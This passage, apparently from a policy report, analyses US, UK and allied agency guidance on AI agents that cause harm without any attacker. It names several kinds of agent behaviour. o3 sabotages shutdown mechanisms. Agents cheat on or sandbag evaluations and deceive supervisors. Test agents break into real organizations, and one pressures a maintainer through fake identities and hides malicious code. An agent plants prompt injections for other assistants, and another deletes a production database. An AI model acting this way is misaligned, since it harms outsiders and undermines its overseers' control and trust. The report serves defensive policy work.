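Mallah argues that ordinary security testing would probably miss such an agent, because testers look for actions that break the rules. He wants testers to observe agents covertly, for long periods and in realistic conditions. He says they should look for agents that collect more access than they need, control what their supervisors see, set up ways to survive a shutdown, or deliberately do badly in tests. This is the most complete set of tests for misalignment in any of the comments described here.

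As evidence of the danger, he cites Palisade Research experiments in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. In those trials, Palisade had not told the model to allow the shutdown. When explicitly told to allow it, o3 interfered in 7 of 100. Both results are troubling, but the first is closer to the phone company's problem, in which an agent removes an obstacle that nobody told it to leave alone.

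Mallah also argues that an agent able to navigate a complex organization can evade that organization's oversight. Agents may be able to do so, but that is little evidence of how often they would want to. Monitoring every office agent as a possible spy would be expensive, and the Frontier Model Forum's simpler advice on privileges might prevent more harm for the money. Mallah's approach is easier to justify for agents with access to critical systems.

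### The gap in NIST's own documents

To support its argument, Anthropic reviewed NIST's existing publications and concluded that they cover outsiders who attack a system and people who deliberately misuse one, but not a working agent that does harm within its permissions.

NIST's guide to misuse risks covers only deliberate misuse, and a footnote excludes accidental harm to public safety. Its guide to secure development covers only the stages before deployment. Anthropic notes that NIST named misaligned goals and deceptive behavior as risks in the April 2024 draft of its generative AI profile, but removed the wording from the final version that July. With its request, CAISI therefore returned to a subject that NIST had taken up and dropped under the previous administration.

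The problem is clearest in NIST's incident response guidance, Special Publication 800-61. All seven of its example incidents begin with "an attacker". It also uses the federal definition of an incident, which includes the phrase "without lawful authority". Anthropic doubts that this phrase fits an agent using access its owner gave it. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Microsoft also commented that the definitions don't fit an authorized agent that causes harm.

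Anthropic asked NIST to start with a shared vocabulary for these failures. That is sensible, but Anthropic sells agents, so its own wording deserves some scrutiny. The company says that "nothing malfunctioned" in such cases, and that they are neither conventional bugs nor user errors. A customer might reply that an agent that bypasses a restriction is a defective product.

One of Anthropic's examples shows how hard it will be to agree on terms. A user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The agent deletes both sets, but the user wanted to delete only that person's emails from the last month. Anthropic treats this as the agent taking an unintended path, although the agent followed the instruction literally. Two people who agree on what happened could easily disagree about whether to call it an error, a badly worded instruction or misalignment.

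Careful wording can't remove the problem. The Center for a New American Security points out in *Agent Security RFI*, its comment on the request, that an agent's behavior comes from what its model learned, so nobody can specify it fully in advance. CAISI avoids much of this argument by defining the risk in terms of its effects, but that definition leaves out deception that harms no data.

### What NIST reported from the comments

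In May 2026, NIST published its summary of the comments, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). According to the abstract, commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats, that these threats discourage adoption, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to explain how to put security measures into practice, promote standards and help organizations share information.

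The abstract does not distinguish attackers from uncompromised models, and it does not mention misaligned objectives. This could be because most people who responded wrote about prompt injection, so it is weak evidence that NIST decided to drop the subject. AI 800-5 also reports other people's views, so it would not commit NIST to any advice on misalignment, however much space it gave the subject.

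### Standards and overlays

On February 17, three weeks before the comment deadline, CAISI launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative with other federal bodies. The initiative's priorities were industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*.

NIST had already begun work on identity, with a concept paper on how organizations should identify agents and authorize their actions. Good identification would help an investigator establish which agent switched off the access check. It wouldn't explain why the agent did so, and it wouldn't have stopped it, because the phone company's agent was the agent it claimed to be. Authorization is more useful here, provided it leads companies to give agents narrower permissions.

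The control overlays NIST was preparing could help a company like this one more. An overlay adapts NIST's large catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, to a particular kind of system, and NIST planned one for single agents and another for groups of agents. Both were still in development in early 2026, although federal agencies were already using agents. Siskind and colleagues complained about this and wanted NIST to publish interim guidance for agencies that couldn't wait.

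NIST wrote the SP 800-53 catalog to protect against human error and natural disasters as well as hostile attacks. An overlay based on it would therefore probably address the shortcut's effects, through controls such as access limits and records of every change. To name the risk itself, NIST would have to add something about the agent's objectives, which catalogs written for ordinary software didn't need to include.

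### What CAISI tested

CAISI's published tests of agents had mostly been about hijacking. After early work together on the AgentDojo framework, CAISI and AISI took part in a much larger public competition with Gray Swan, an AI security company. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

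An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful task and gave its user no sign of having done so. The organizers therefore measured only deception caused by an attacker, and the rates don't measure how often the same agents mislead their users without an attack.

However, CAISI had come across misbehavior without an attacker in its own work. In his comment, Mallah cites a post from CAISI's research blog about agents that cheat in evaluations. His examples of cheating are searching for the answers, exploiting flaws in the test, and denying service to the computers that run it. Evaluators care about cheating mainly because it makes their scores meaningless.

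It is also very close to the risk that CAISI described in its request. An agent that overloads a test server to improve its score has gamed its goal and made a system unavailable without an attacker. CAISI could have developed such cases into a security test for uncompromised models, alongside its hijacking tests. That would have given agencies and buyers a way to measure the risk, which the Princeton researchers' work on reliability only partly provides.

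### The October practices

Later in 2026, a NIST guideline included CAISI's concern about uncompromised models, but the guideline was about incidents in AI laboratories. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. In an abstract that NIST (2026) published, one speaker argued that every phase of incident response needs rethinking when "the asset under attack" is a model or an agent, so the speaker apparently still had an attacker in mind.

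By October, NIST, the NSA and CISA had issued ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while developers train or evaluate advanced models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. CAISI developed them under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the White House told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The practices deal with agents that act without instruction and undermine their operators' rules or safeguards. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and include shutting down undesired behavior and confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work.

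The document's scope is almost the reverse of that of ordinary security guidance. As an executive at the security company Mitiga explains in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the document excludes the actions of an agent that follows a prompt injection or a backdoor, because under the agencies' definition that agent is acting on instructions. Of the risks in CAISI's January request, this leaves only the one from uncompromised models. The practices name that risk and give controls for it, which CAISI had not done in January.

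Between January and October, the agencies also changed their test from whether an agent's behavior threatened confidentiality, availability or integrity to whether it undermined an operator's controls. An agent that deceives its supervisors to avoid oversight could meet the October test without touching any protected data. But an agent that clears a backlog by closing tickets unread might break no rule, even though the company's records would wrongly show the problems as solved.

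It is unclear whether the October wording covers the shortcut taken by the phone company's agent. The agent disabled a safeguard, the access check, without being told to. But ExecutiveGov describes the relevant safeguards as those meant to limit a task or preserve human oversight, and the company had installed the access check to protect customers from strangers.

The agencies wrote mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but added that the practices "may also apply to deployers". A deployer could use the advice on containment, but the executive at Mitiga, whose company sells security services, notes that the monitoring advice omits identity systems and access tokens. Records of those may be the best ones available to a company that rents an agent, because the vendor keeps the logs of the agent's reasoning.

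CISA and the NSA advised deployers on misaligned agents in the joint guidance of May 2026, but NIST's own work for deployers was less advanced. On December 1, in IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, the security chief of the software company Trellix described the government's efforts on agents as "barely starting". The article also described an incident in May at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses. An AI agent responded to mismatched credentials during a routine task by deleting the production database and its backups. According to the company's chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run such commands without asking anyone.

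## The joint guidance of six agencies, May 2026

In May 2026, six security agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a guide for organizations that build or use AI agents. The agencies were the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA, the NSA, the NCSC and their counterparts in Canada and New Zealand. They recommended dozens of controls, whereas CAISI had offered no remedies in January when it made uncompromised models its third category of risk.

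### Scope and the basic rule

The scope clause lists the risks of agents' behavior separately from threats and vulnerabilities. An agent's behavior can therefore be a security problem even if no attacker exploits it. Unlike Singapore's CSA, the six agencies did not include a clause setting AI safety aside.

The agencies' definition of an agent makes the shortcut look almost normal. They write that agents differ from ordinary language models partly because agents can accomplish "underspecified objectives", so a manager who tells an agent to cut the ticket backlog and doesn't mention the access check is using it as intended. Their example of an agent's goal is "minimise downtime for this server", which is nearly the same as the goal in their later example of specification gaming, where an agent disables security updates to avoid reboots.

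The agencies' basic rule is that organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and should first consider whether they could simplify or drop the task instead. A phone company that followed this rule would not have let an agent open customer accounts.

The agencies probably did not expect everyone to follow the rule limiting agents to low-risk tasks. They note that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities" in infrastructure and defense, and recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, which an agent limited to low-risk tasks would never take. The rest of the advice makes more sense as help for organizations that already use agents for riskier tasks, or soon will.

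The agencies also want organizations to handle AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks. CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* describes this as their central message. This approach helps with misaligned agents because it makes an existing security team responsible for them. But that team's habits and procedures come from years of dealing with intruders, and some of the agencies' advice also focuses on intruders.

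### Five categories of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with a scenario.

| Category | The concern | The scenario | What starts the trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | A procurement agent can change contracts and approve payments | An attacker compromises a minor tool and inherits the agent's access |
| Design and configuration | Poor setup leaves openings | A support agent looks up customer accounts | An attacker compromises a scheduling component |
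| Behavior | An agent acts unexpectedly, causes harm or becomes exploitable | A patching agent deletes firewall logs | A malicious insider asks it to |
| Structural | Failures spread between connected agents and tools | Agents keep handing each other vague subtasks until the system strains | A small coordination flaw, which a bad tool then makes worse |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace why something happened | Several agents jointly approve a payment or update a record | An error somewhere in the chain |

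The accountability scenario needs no attacker, and the structural scenario also begins with an accident, although a malicious or misconfigured tool enters later. Oddly, the behavior scenario does need an attacker, even though a reader would most expect an example without one in that category.

The design scenario, like the phone company example, involves an agent that handles support tickets and has broad access to accounts. In the agencies' version, the system checks the agent's permissions only once, at startup, and relies on that result from then on. An attacker who gets in later can therefore use account functions that should need a new check for each request. Checking each request would stop that attacker, but the phone company's agent would have passed every check because its administrator role was valid all afternoon.

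### The behavior category

The text of the behavior category covers much more than its scenario. The text has four parts, and only one is mainly about attackers.

The agencies describe three kinds of *goal misalignment*. The first is specification gaming, as in the uptime example. The second is over-optimization, where an agent pursues a reasonable target to an unsafe extreme because nobody enforced a limit. For instance, the phone company's agent might close every ticket that had been open for more than an hour. The third is misreading what people want, especially when the task is ambiguous. Specification gaming can follow from a clear instruction, unlike CSA's "rogue actions", which depend on an ambiguous or malicious one.

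The part on *deceptive behavior* is more surprising in a document from security agencies. The agencies warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, because developers optimize them to do well on important tests. The agencies also say that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their abilities and intentions. An agent might misreport its actions to avoid a shutdown, or find a security flaw and conceal it.

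The agencies cite no experiments for these claims and word them with some care, describing actions that people "would interpret as" deceptive and putting the agent's "awareness" of a test in quotation marks. This wording suits security staff, who need to know that an agent's report may be false but don't have to decide whether the agent meant to lie. Unlike CAISI's January wording, the guidance doesn't require the deception to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability.

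*Emergent capabilities* are abilities that designers neither programmed nor expected. The agencies are particularly concerned about agents combining tools in unforeseen ways. Suppose an agent is allowed to export a list of open tickets and to email customers. Each permission is fairly harmless on its own, so someone who reviewed them one at a time might well approve both. But if the agent emails the list to everyone on it, it causes a data breach.

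The last part, *malicious exploitation*, deals with attackers and covers prompt injection, jailbreaking, poisoned training data and inputs designed to confuse a model. The agencies warn that an attacker could use a compromised agent as an insider threat, stealing data while the agent appears to work normally. The EU code of practice goes further and allows for a model that acts as a hostile insider without outside help. The joint guidance describes such behavior in its discussion of deception but doesn't call it an insider threat, so a team with an existing insider threat program might not think to include it.

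### Controls aimed at the agent's own behavior

The agencies organize their controls by stage, from design to operation, rather than by cause. Several controls still address agents that no one has attacked, though some would have helped the phone company much more than others.

| Control | Would it catch the shortcut? |
|---|---|
| Adversarial testing and reward modelling to detect specification gaming | Probably, if the test included a ticket target and customers who never enter the code |
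| Comparing the agent's active objectives with an approved baseline before it acts | Only if "switch off the access check" appeared as an objective of its own |
| Flagging gaps between stated intentions and observed behavior | Not if the agent stated its plan openly |
| Cross-checking the agent's reports against system logs | Yes, if its report left out the change to the access check |
| Explicit "do-not-do" rules | Yes, if somebody had thought to list the access check and the system enforced the list |
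| Regular tests of whether the agent can bypass safeguards | Quite likely |

Reward modelling means training a second model to score the agent's behavior, and the agent learns from those scores. The agencies want the scores to reflect security constraints as well as performance. An agent that halved a backlog by removing a safeguard would then score badly and might learn not to do it.

This control and the testing for specification gaming appear in a section that the agencies consider most relevant to developers and vendors. A developer can train an agent to leave safeguards alone in general, but it doesn't know that one customer will set a ticket target and connect the agent to an access check. The phone company knows both, but it would have to notice that a section written mainly for developers and vendors also applied to its support desk.

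The second control in the table is monitoring for what the agencies call "goal drift", in which an agent's objectives gradually move away from the approved ones. The phone company's agent didn't drift, because its objective was to reduce the number of open tickets, as the manager had approved. The control is better suited to an agent that starts by handling tickets and, after a week of reading complaints, begins issuing refunds.

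Comparing what an agent says it will do with what it does is also good for catching deception. But an agent that announced "I will disable the verification step to clear the queue" and then did so would pass this check, so someone would have to read the announcement and object. These two monitoring controls deal with agents that change or hide their goals, and the phone company's agent did neither.

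If agents behave differently under evaluation, a clean result may mean only that the agent detected the test. The agencies suggest varying the test conditions, including timing and whether other agents are present, and they want evaluation to continue after deployment. Even so, they acknowledge that gaps in current methods make reliable validation "nearly impossible".

### Controls that work whatever the cause

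Much of the advice doesn't depend on knowing why an agent misbehaves, which is reasonable because tests are unreliable. The most important example is least privilege. The agencies also recommend credentials that expire when a task ends, separate environments for high-risk agents, and a gradual rollout in which an agent earns more autonomy. They advise that an agent's permissions shrink automatically when it behaves unexpectedly.

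Human approval might have been the best protection for the phone company. The agencies want a person to approve any high-impact action, and they insist that designers or operators decide which actions those are. If the agent made that decision, it could classify a change to the access check as routine. The agencies also recommend preventing agents from altering logs and holding any request to delete them until a person has reviewed it. These measures would have stopped the insider in their patching scenario, and would also stop an agent from hiding a mistake.

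Some controls work only against attackers. Filters for prompt injection look for malicious instructions, and the shortcut contained none. *Cryptographic attestation* requires an agent to prove that it is running the expected, unmodified code, and the phone company's agent could have proved this at any time. Signed commands wouldn't have helped either, because the instruction did come from the manager.

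By the standard set out earlier, the agencies *name* the risk and *give controls aimed at it*, the fullest of the four answers. The EU code does both too, but it binds only the developers of the largest models, so the agencies' document is more useful to the phone company.

### Where the attacker returns

The agencies are less consistent on planning and response. They present their best practices as a way to reduce "the likelihood of compromise", although many of those practices also limit an agent that nobody has compromised. In the part on performance monitoring, they say that degraded or unusual performance could be a sign of compromise. Such monitoring might miss a case like the phone company's agent, which had its best afternoon ever, because few people would set an alert for a sudden improvement, even though it is unusual.

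A more practical problem is that the agencies use "rogue agents" to mean compromised agents, while OWASP, the software security nonprofit, uses the term for nearly the opposite. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) defines rogue agents by "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", and gives the example of the Replit incident, in which a coding agent deleted a production database. It lists attacks that redirect an agent separately, as "Agent Goal Hijack".

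The agencies' list of further reading includes OWASP's top ten, which defines rogue agents in a way that conflicts with the guidance. If members of a response team have read different documents, some will respond to a report of a rogue agent by looking for an intruder, while others will check the agent's instructions.

For threat modelling, the agencies point organizations to OWASP and to MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. The gaps they acknowledge in these resources are "attack vectors" that the catalogs may have missed, and they recommend sharing information about malicious actors and techniques. They could also have asked companies to share examples of agents meeting their targets in harmful ways, which would have been more useful to the phone company than another list of attacks.

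The clearest lapse is in the incident procedures, which cover only "agent compromise". Two other passages partly make up for this. In an appendix of basic prerequisites, the agencies ask organizations to plan and test their incident response, and they don't mention compromise there. They also want companies to prioritize reviewing cases in which an agent triggers a guardrail or a person refuses its request, both of which can happen without an attacker. But this review would not have covered the phone company's agent, which triggered no guardrail and asked nobody.

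One could argue that none of this matters much, because the agencies' conclusion advises organizations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. A company that followed this advice would limit what any agent could do. Those limits would hold whether the agent was hijacked, confused or misaligned, so the company wouldn't need a separate theory of misalignment.

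That is a strong argument about prevention, but a weaker one about how to respond to an incident. If a hidden instruction caused the damage, the phone company has to remove the malicious ticket and look for others. If the target caused it, the company has to change the target or the agent's permissions. Searching through tickets would then waste time while the agent may be about to repeat the damage. The advice to expect surprises therefore makes up for much of what the threat modelling lacks, but not for incident procedures that assume a compromise.

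### Hazard analysis

Near the end of the document, the agencies recommend a method that could fill this gap, *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), along with its security version, STPA-Sec. Engineers developed STPA for safety-critical industries. The agencies recommend it on the grounds that risks often arise from interactions between models, people, tools and guardrails, where no single part has a flaw.

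Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, explain why STPA suits AI. Older methods mostly trace an accident to a broken component. STPA treats safety as keeping a system within limits, so it can also find cases where every AI model works as its developers trained it to and harm still follows. They add that the method applies equally well to security.

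The phone company could carry out the four steps as follows.

1. *Losses and hazards.* The company lists the outcomes it wants to avoid, such as a stranger taking over a customer's number. It then identifies the state of the system that could lead there, which is that somebody can open an account without proving who they are.
2. *Control structure.* It draws a diagram of who or what controls what. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), the controllers can be people, teams, programs or agents. Here the manager directs the agent, and the agent controls the tickets and, because of its login, the access check. The manager gets one number back, the count of open tickets.
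3. *Unsafe control actions.* For each thing a controller can do, the company asks when doing it would be dangerous. "The agent switches off the access check while accounts are reachable" would be near the top of the list.
4. *Loss scenarios.* Finally, it asks what could lead the agent to do that. An attacker might have hidden an instruction in a ticket, a temporary worker might have asked for it, or the ticket target might have rewarded it.

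The attacker appears only in the last step, as one of several possible explanations. A threat model usually starts with the attacker, so it can leave out the shortcut without anyone noticing. The diagram also shows that the manager's only feedback was a number that improved when the agent did something dangerous, a weakness separate from the AI model.

For incidents, the agencies recommend a companion method, *Causal Analysis using System Theory* (CAST), which looks for causes across the whole system. After finding no intruder, the phone company's response team could use CAST to ask why a support agent had an administrator's role, why nobody received an alert when the setting changed, and why the target counted only open tickets. The agencies also recommend using both methods for safety and security together, which is nearly the opposite of CSA's decision to keep safety and security apart.

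Barrett and colleagues state that their framework doesn't attempt to address alignment. An analyst can write "the model has an objective we don't know about" as a loss scenario, but the diagram won't show whether this is true or how likely it is. The company still needs tests of the model to find that out.

A later study suggests what the approach can add to such tests. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They assumed the company already had monitoring, code review, access controls and some sandboxing, and asked what could still go wrong.

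Many of the weaknesses were in the organization around the agent. Developers' published frameworks described access controls and lists of permitted commands but didn't specify who wrote the policies behind them. Reviewers checked each code change separately, so they could miss a gradual loosening of security. A monitoring delay of 30 minutes might be too long for an agent that works quickly. The documents named one controller who could expand an agent's deployment but nobody who could reduce it.

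The phone company probably has similar problems. Somebody gave its agent an administrator's role to save time, and perhaps nobody was assigned to review that choice later. Testing the model wouldn't have revealed this.

Carlucci and colleagues caution that their findings concern what companies have published, and that internal practice may be better. They also acknowledge that different analysts would plausibly draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They kept their model simple because a full one would have been too dense for an exploratory study. A phone company with a small security team may not be able to produce even the simple version.

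The method appears under "Defend against future risks", in a part that asks security practitioners and researchers to help develop standards. The threat modelling and incident advice comes earlier, among the steps for deploying an agent. A company could therefore follow all of those steps without reading about the method that would correct them.

### How the signatories presented it

The agencies announced the guidance separately, and some of them gave misalignment more prominence than others.

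The NSA (2026) published its release on April 30, a day before CISA's bulletin. The release describes the behavior category as "goal misalignment, specification gaming, deceptive behavior, and emergent capabilities", omitting malicious exploitation, the only part that depends on attackers. Someone who read only the release would conclude that behavior risks come from the agent itself. That is striking for an intelligence agency whose own reporting rules were then about compromise and unauthorized access. But a press officer may have left the item out only to shorten the list.

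CISA used vaguer terms. In its bulletin, CISA (2026) lists "emergent behaviors" among the new cybersecurity risks, between privilege escalation and accountability gaps, and urges readers to defend against "agentic AI-related threats". Its news release, which appears in HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI*, is closer to the NSA's version because it lists "behavioral misalignment" among cybersecurity risks. In the same release, Acting Director Nick Andersen tied CISA's work on AI adoption to President Trump's cyber strategy. A US agency in 2026 could apparently mention misalignment as long as it presented it as a cybersecurity issue.

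Australia published the guidance, but its announcement doesn't mention misalignment. It attributes the risks to agents' autonomy, their connections to other systems and their reliance on language models (ASD's ACSC, 2026). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* doesn't mention misalignment either, and it repeats the phrase about reducing the likelihood of compromise. New Zealand's agency copied the scope clause, including the part on agents' behavior, onto its page for the guidance. These notices are short, so their omissions are weak evidence of disagreement.

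Two weeks later, Britain's NCSC published its own summary, *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (2026), which New Business reprinted. The NCSC asks organizations to consider the consequences if an agent misreads its task, exceeds its limits or is manipulated. The first two can happen without an attacker. The NCSC also warns that agents are unpredictable when a goal can be read in a way people wouldn't expect, which describes the phone company's problem well. The summary uses none of the technical vocabulary of misalignment.

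The NCSC's summary is stricter than the joint guidance in one respect. The NCSC says that an organization isn't ready to deploy an agent if it can't understand, monitor or contain the agent's actions. Taken literally, this might rule out nearly every agent, since the NCSC also says that advanced AI is notoriously hard to interpret. The NCSC presumably means that staff should be able to follow what an agent did, even if they can't fully explain why.

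The biggest change is that the NCSC broadened the incident advice, although it presented its blog post as a summary of the key points. The joint document asked for procedures for agent compromise. The NCSC's post says response plans should cover agents' "failures, misuse and loss of control", a line that Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* also reported.

There is no public explanation for the difference. The NCSC may have noticed the gap, or somebody may have chosen more natural words for a general audience. Either way, a British company that follows the blog post would need a plan that covers an agent nobody had attacked.

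The NCSC didn't define loss of control. The shortcut doesn't meet the EU code's definition, but it would still count as a failure, so the company would need a plan for it. The NCSC also says that before connecting an agent to real systems, companies should decide who can stop it and make sure this person has the authority and incentive to do so. At the phone company, that person would have had to stop an agent that was exceeding its target.

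## The agent incidents of summer 2026 and how the agencies responded

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of several organizations, although no attacker had told them to. Most of the agents were taking tests of their hacking skills. Until then, security agencies had written about misaligned agents mostly hypothetically. Britain's NCSC and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) responded to these incidents within weeks.

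### Break-ins during tests

Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. They gained access to its production database, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorized message board. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. If that is right, the case is close to specification gaming, because the agents had shifted their attention from the exercise to the score.

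On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during tests going back to April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the test environments connected to the internet.

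A model that attacks a system it is treating as a practice target is following its instructions, and whoever set up the test made the mistake. Anthropic's case may therefore involve little or no misalignment. But it also involves no attacker, so an agency still has to decide whether to cover it.

In a third case, an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website in June, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reported that the agent accessed private data, but that the Australian government said it knew of no access to personal medical records and had no evidence of a wider compromise. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, and Meta and Google had each disclosed an escape from a test environment.

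Many people called these agents "rogue". Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable objected that the label was "a dangerous way of deflecting blame", TechRadar reports. His objection is reasonable, particularly in Anthropic's case, because "rogue" implies that the agent is at fault. The joint guidance had also used the word for agents that an attacker had compromised, which these were not.

### AISI's incident

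The best public account of such an incident is *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute tested seven models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for hacking exercises. It ran its challenge 122 times while comparing a new range with an existing one. Across 10 of those runs, it counted 19 actions that agents took against real people or organizations on the internet.

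| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The worst of these actions came from an agent that wanted an open-source project to accept malicious code. The agent researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no real-world harm as a result, though some of the agents' actions had limited effects.

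Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in about a fifth of its runs, but that figure is a poor guide to how often it would do so under other conditions. To measure the most the models could do, AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, and had given the agents internet access. Customers cannot buy the models in this configuration.

The nine runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, so the runs probably should not be counted as nine separate decisions to misbehave.

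AISI attributes the behavior partly to its own mistakes. In several runs, an error in the prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the intended scope. AISI also had not told the agents to stay off the wider internet or leave real people alone, because it had not thought such instructions necessary. But the faulty prompt does not fully explain the behavior, since some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

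The institute also doesn't know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and describes its evidence on this as mixed. The answer matters a good deal in deciding whether to call the behavior misalignment. An agent that deceives someone it believes is a character in an exercise is less worrying than one that knows the person is real, although the maintainer would have had the same malicious code in his project either way.

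The behavior began on July 25, but AISI's security team did not notice unusual data leaving the institute's systems until the morning of July 28. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. They had found the problem through general network monitoring, because nobody was using a system designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI has since promised real-time monitoring, tighter controls on internet access and checks that a challenge can be solved by the intended route. It also planned to have METR review the incident.

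Somebody defending a network against intruders would rarely think of that last check, on whether the task is solvable. It would have helped the phone company in the earlier example, whose agent could not properly close many of its tickets while the access check was on.

### One organization's shortcut, another's attack

The agents in the summer's incidents mostly harmed or threatened outsiders, whereas the phone company's agent harmed the company itself and its customers. OpenAI's agents had no right to be in Hugging Face's systems, so even the narrower American and Singaporean definitions of an incident would cover what they did fairly easily.

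An agency that considers only attackers can therefore still help the victims of such an agent without taking a position on misalignment. It can tell them to fix their software and watch their networks, as it always has. AISI gave the public this sort of advice, recommending basic security measures, caution with code from outside, and the NCSC's free Early Warning service. It was still unclear how agencies would advise the organizations that run the agents.

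AISI also found that its agent tried to hijack other AI systems by planting hidden instructions where it reasoned that coding assistants might read and execute them. If this had worked, the assistants would have been victims of ordinary prompt injection, but the attacker would have been a model that nobody had hijacked.

By October, NIST, the NSA and CISA had issued practices for AI laboratories. These exclude agents that follow a prompt injection, so they would cover the agent that planted the instructions but not an assistant that obeyed them. This division makes sense for investigating why a laboratory's own model misbehaved, but it would be less helpful to a laboratory that was running both agents and had to stop them quickly.

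### The NCSC's statement of August 4

The NCSC first responded through its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse. In a statement of August 4 that the UK Defence Journal quotes at length, he referred to models "carrying out unsanctioned actions" and, in some cases, to "human-like deceptive behaviour on the open internet". He did not discuss individual cases.

Whitehouse treated the models' own behavior as the danger and did not suggest that anyone had compromised them. He called for strong safeguards from the start, real-time oversight and clear plans for unexpected events, and said that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough. In AISI's incident, for example, the agents were active for up to three days before anyone noticed.

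The statement *names* the risk by the standard set out at the start. Whitehouse arguably gave controls too, because he linked his remedies to the risk, but they were too general for a company to apply. He ended with a reminder to follow the NCSC's security fundamentals, which would help the victims of a misbehaving agent more than the company running it.

### The NCSC's interim advice of August 20

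On August 20, the NCSC published much more specific interim advice on managing the cyber risk of agents. According to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup*, the advice is for people who design and operate systems for agents, in organizations of any size. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* gives the fullest account of it.

The advice covers agents with a lot of autonomy, especially where "unintended actions" could come from an agent's instructions, its tools or the systems it can reach. Any of these can cause such actions without an attacker. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, the NCSC also warns that agents can pursue goals in unintended or undesirable ways if people don't clearly define the goals or how they expect the agent to achieve them. The phone company's problem closely fits this description.

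The NCSC's first recommendation is to decide how much autonomy the agent needs. A person might approve each action in advance, monitor the agent and step in when necessary, or leave it to work alone. The phone company had left its agent to work alone without really deciding to.

The organization should then write down what is inside and outside the agent's scope, including any red lines. It should also tell the agent what it may do and when it must stop and ask a person. Turner reports the NCSC's reminder that an agent lacks common sense and may interpret goals "in literal or unexpected ways". These controls address an agent's own behavior, and a company worried only about hackers would have little reason to adopt most of them.

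The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions, which addresses a cause of misbehavior that most agency guidance does not cover. A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. During a long task, the software around the model may compress earlier text to make room, and an instruction such as "leave the access check on" could be lost. The agent would then break a rule it had previously followed, with no attacker and no change in its objective.

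It also warns organizations not to rely on prompts, or on the safeguards that developers build into models. For this reason much of the advice is about technical limits that apply whatever the agent tries to do:

- Every agent should run in a sandbox, with network access denied by default and only the necessary connections permitted.
- Each agent should have its own identity, as few permissions as possible and credentials that expire quickly.
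- Staff should be able to analyze an agent's transcripts alongside network and access logs, both as it works and afterwards.
- Somebody should be able to stop the agent immediately, which may mean cutting its network access and its connection to the underlying model.

The NCSC grades network restrictions on a four-level scale, from unrestricted access at the bottom to no outside connection and a locally hosted model at the top. AISI's evaluation would apparently have been at or near the bottom, because the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. A second scale grades how well an organization separates the agent's computing from its other work.

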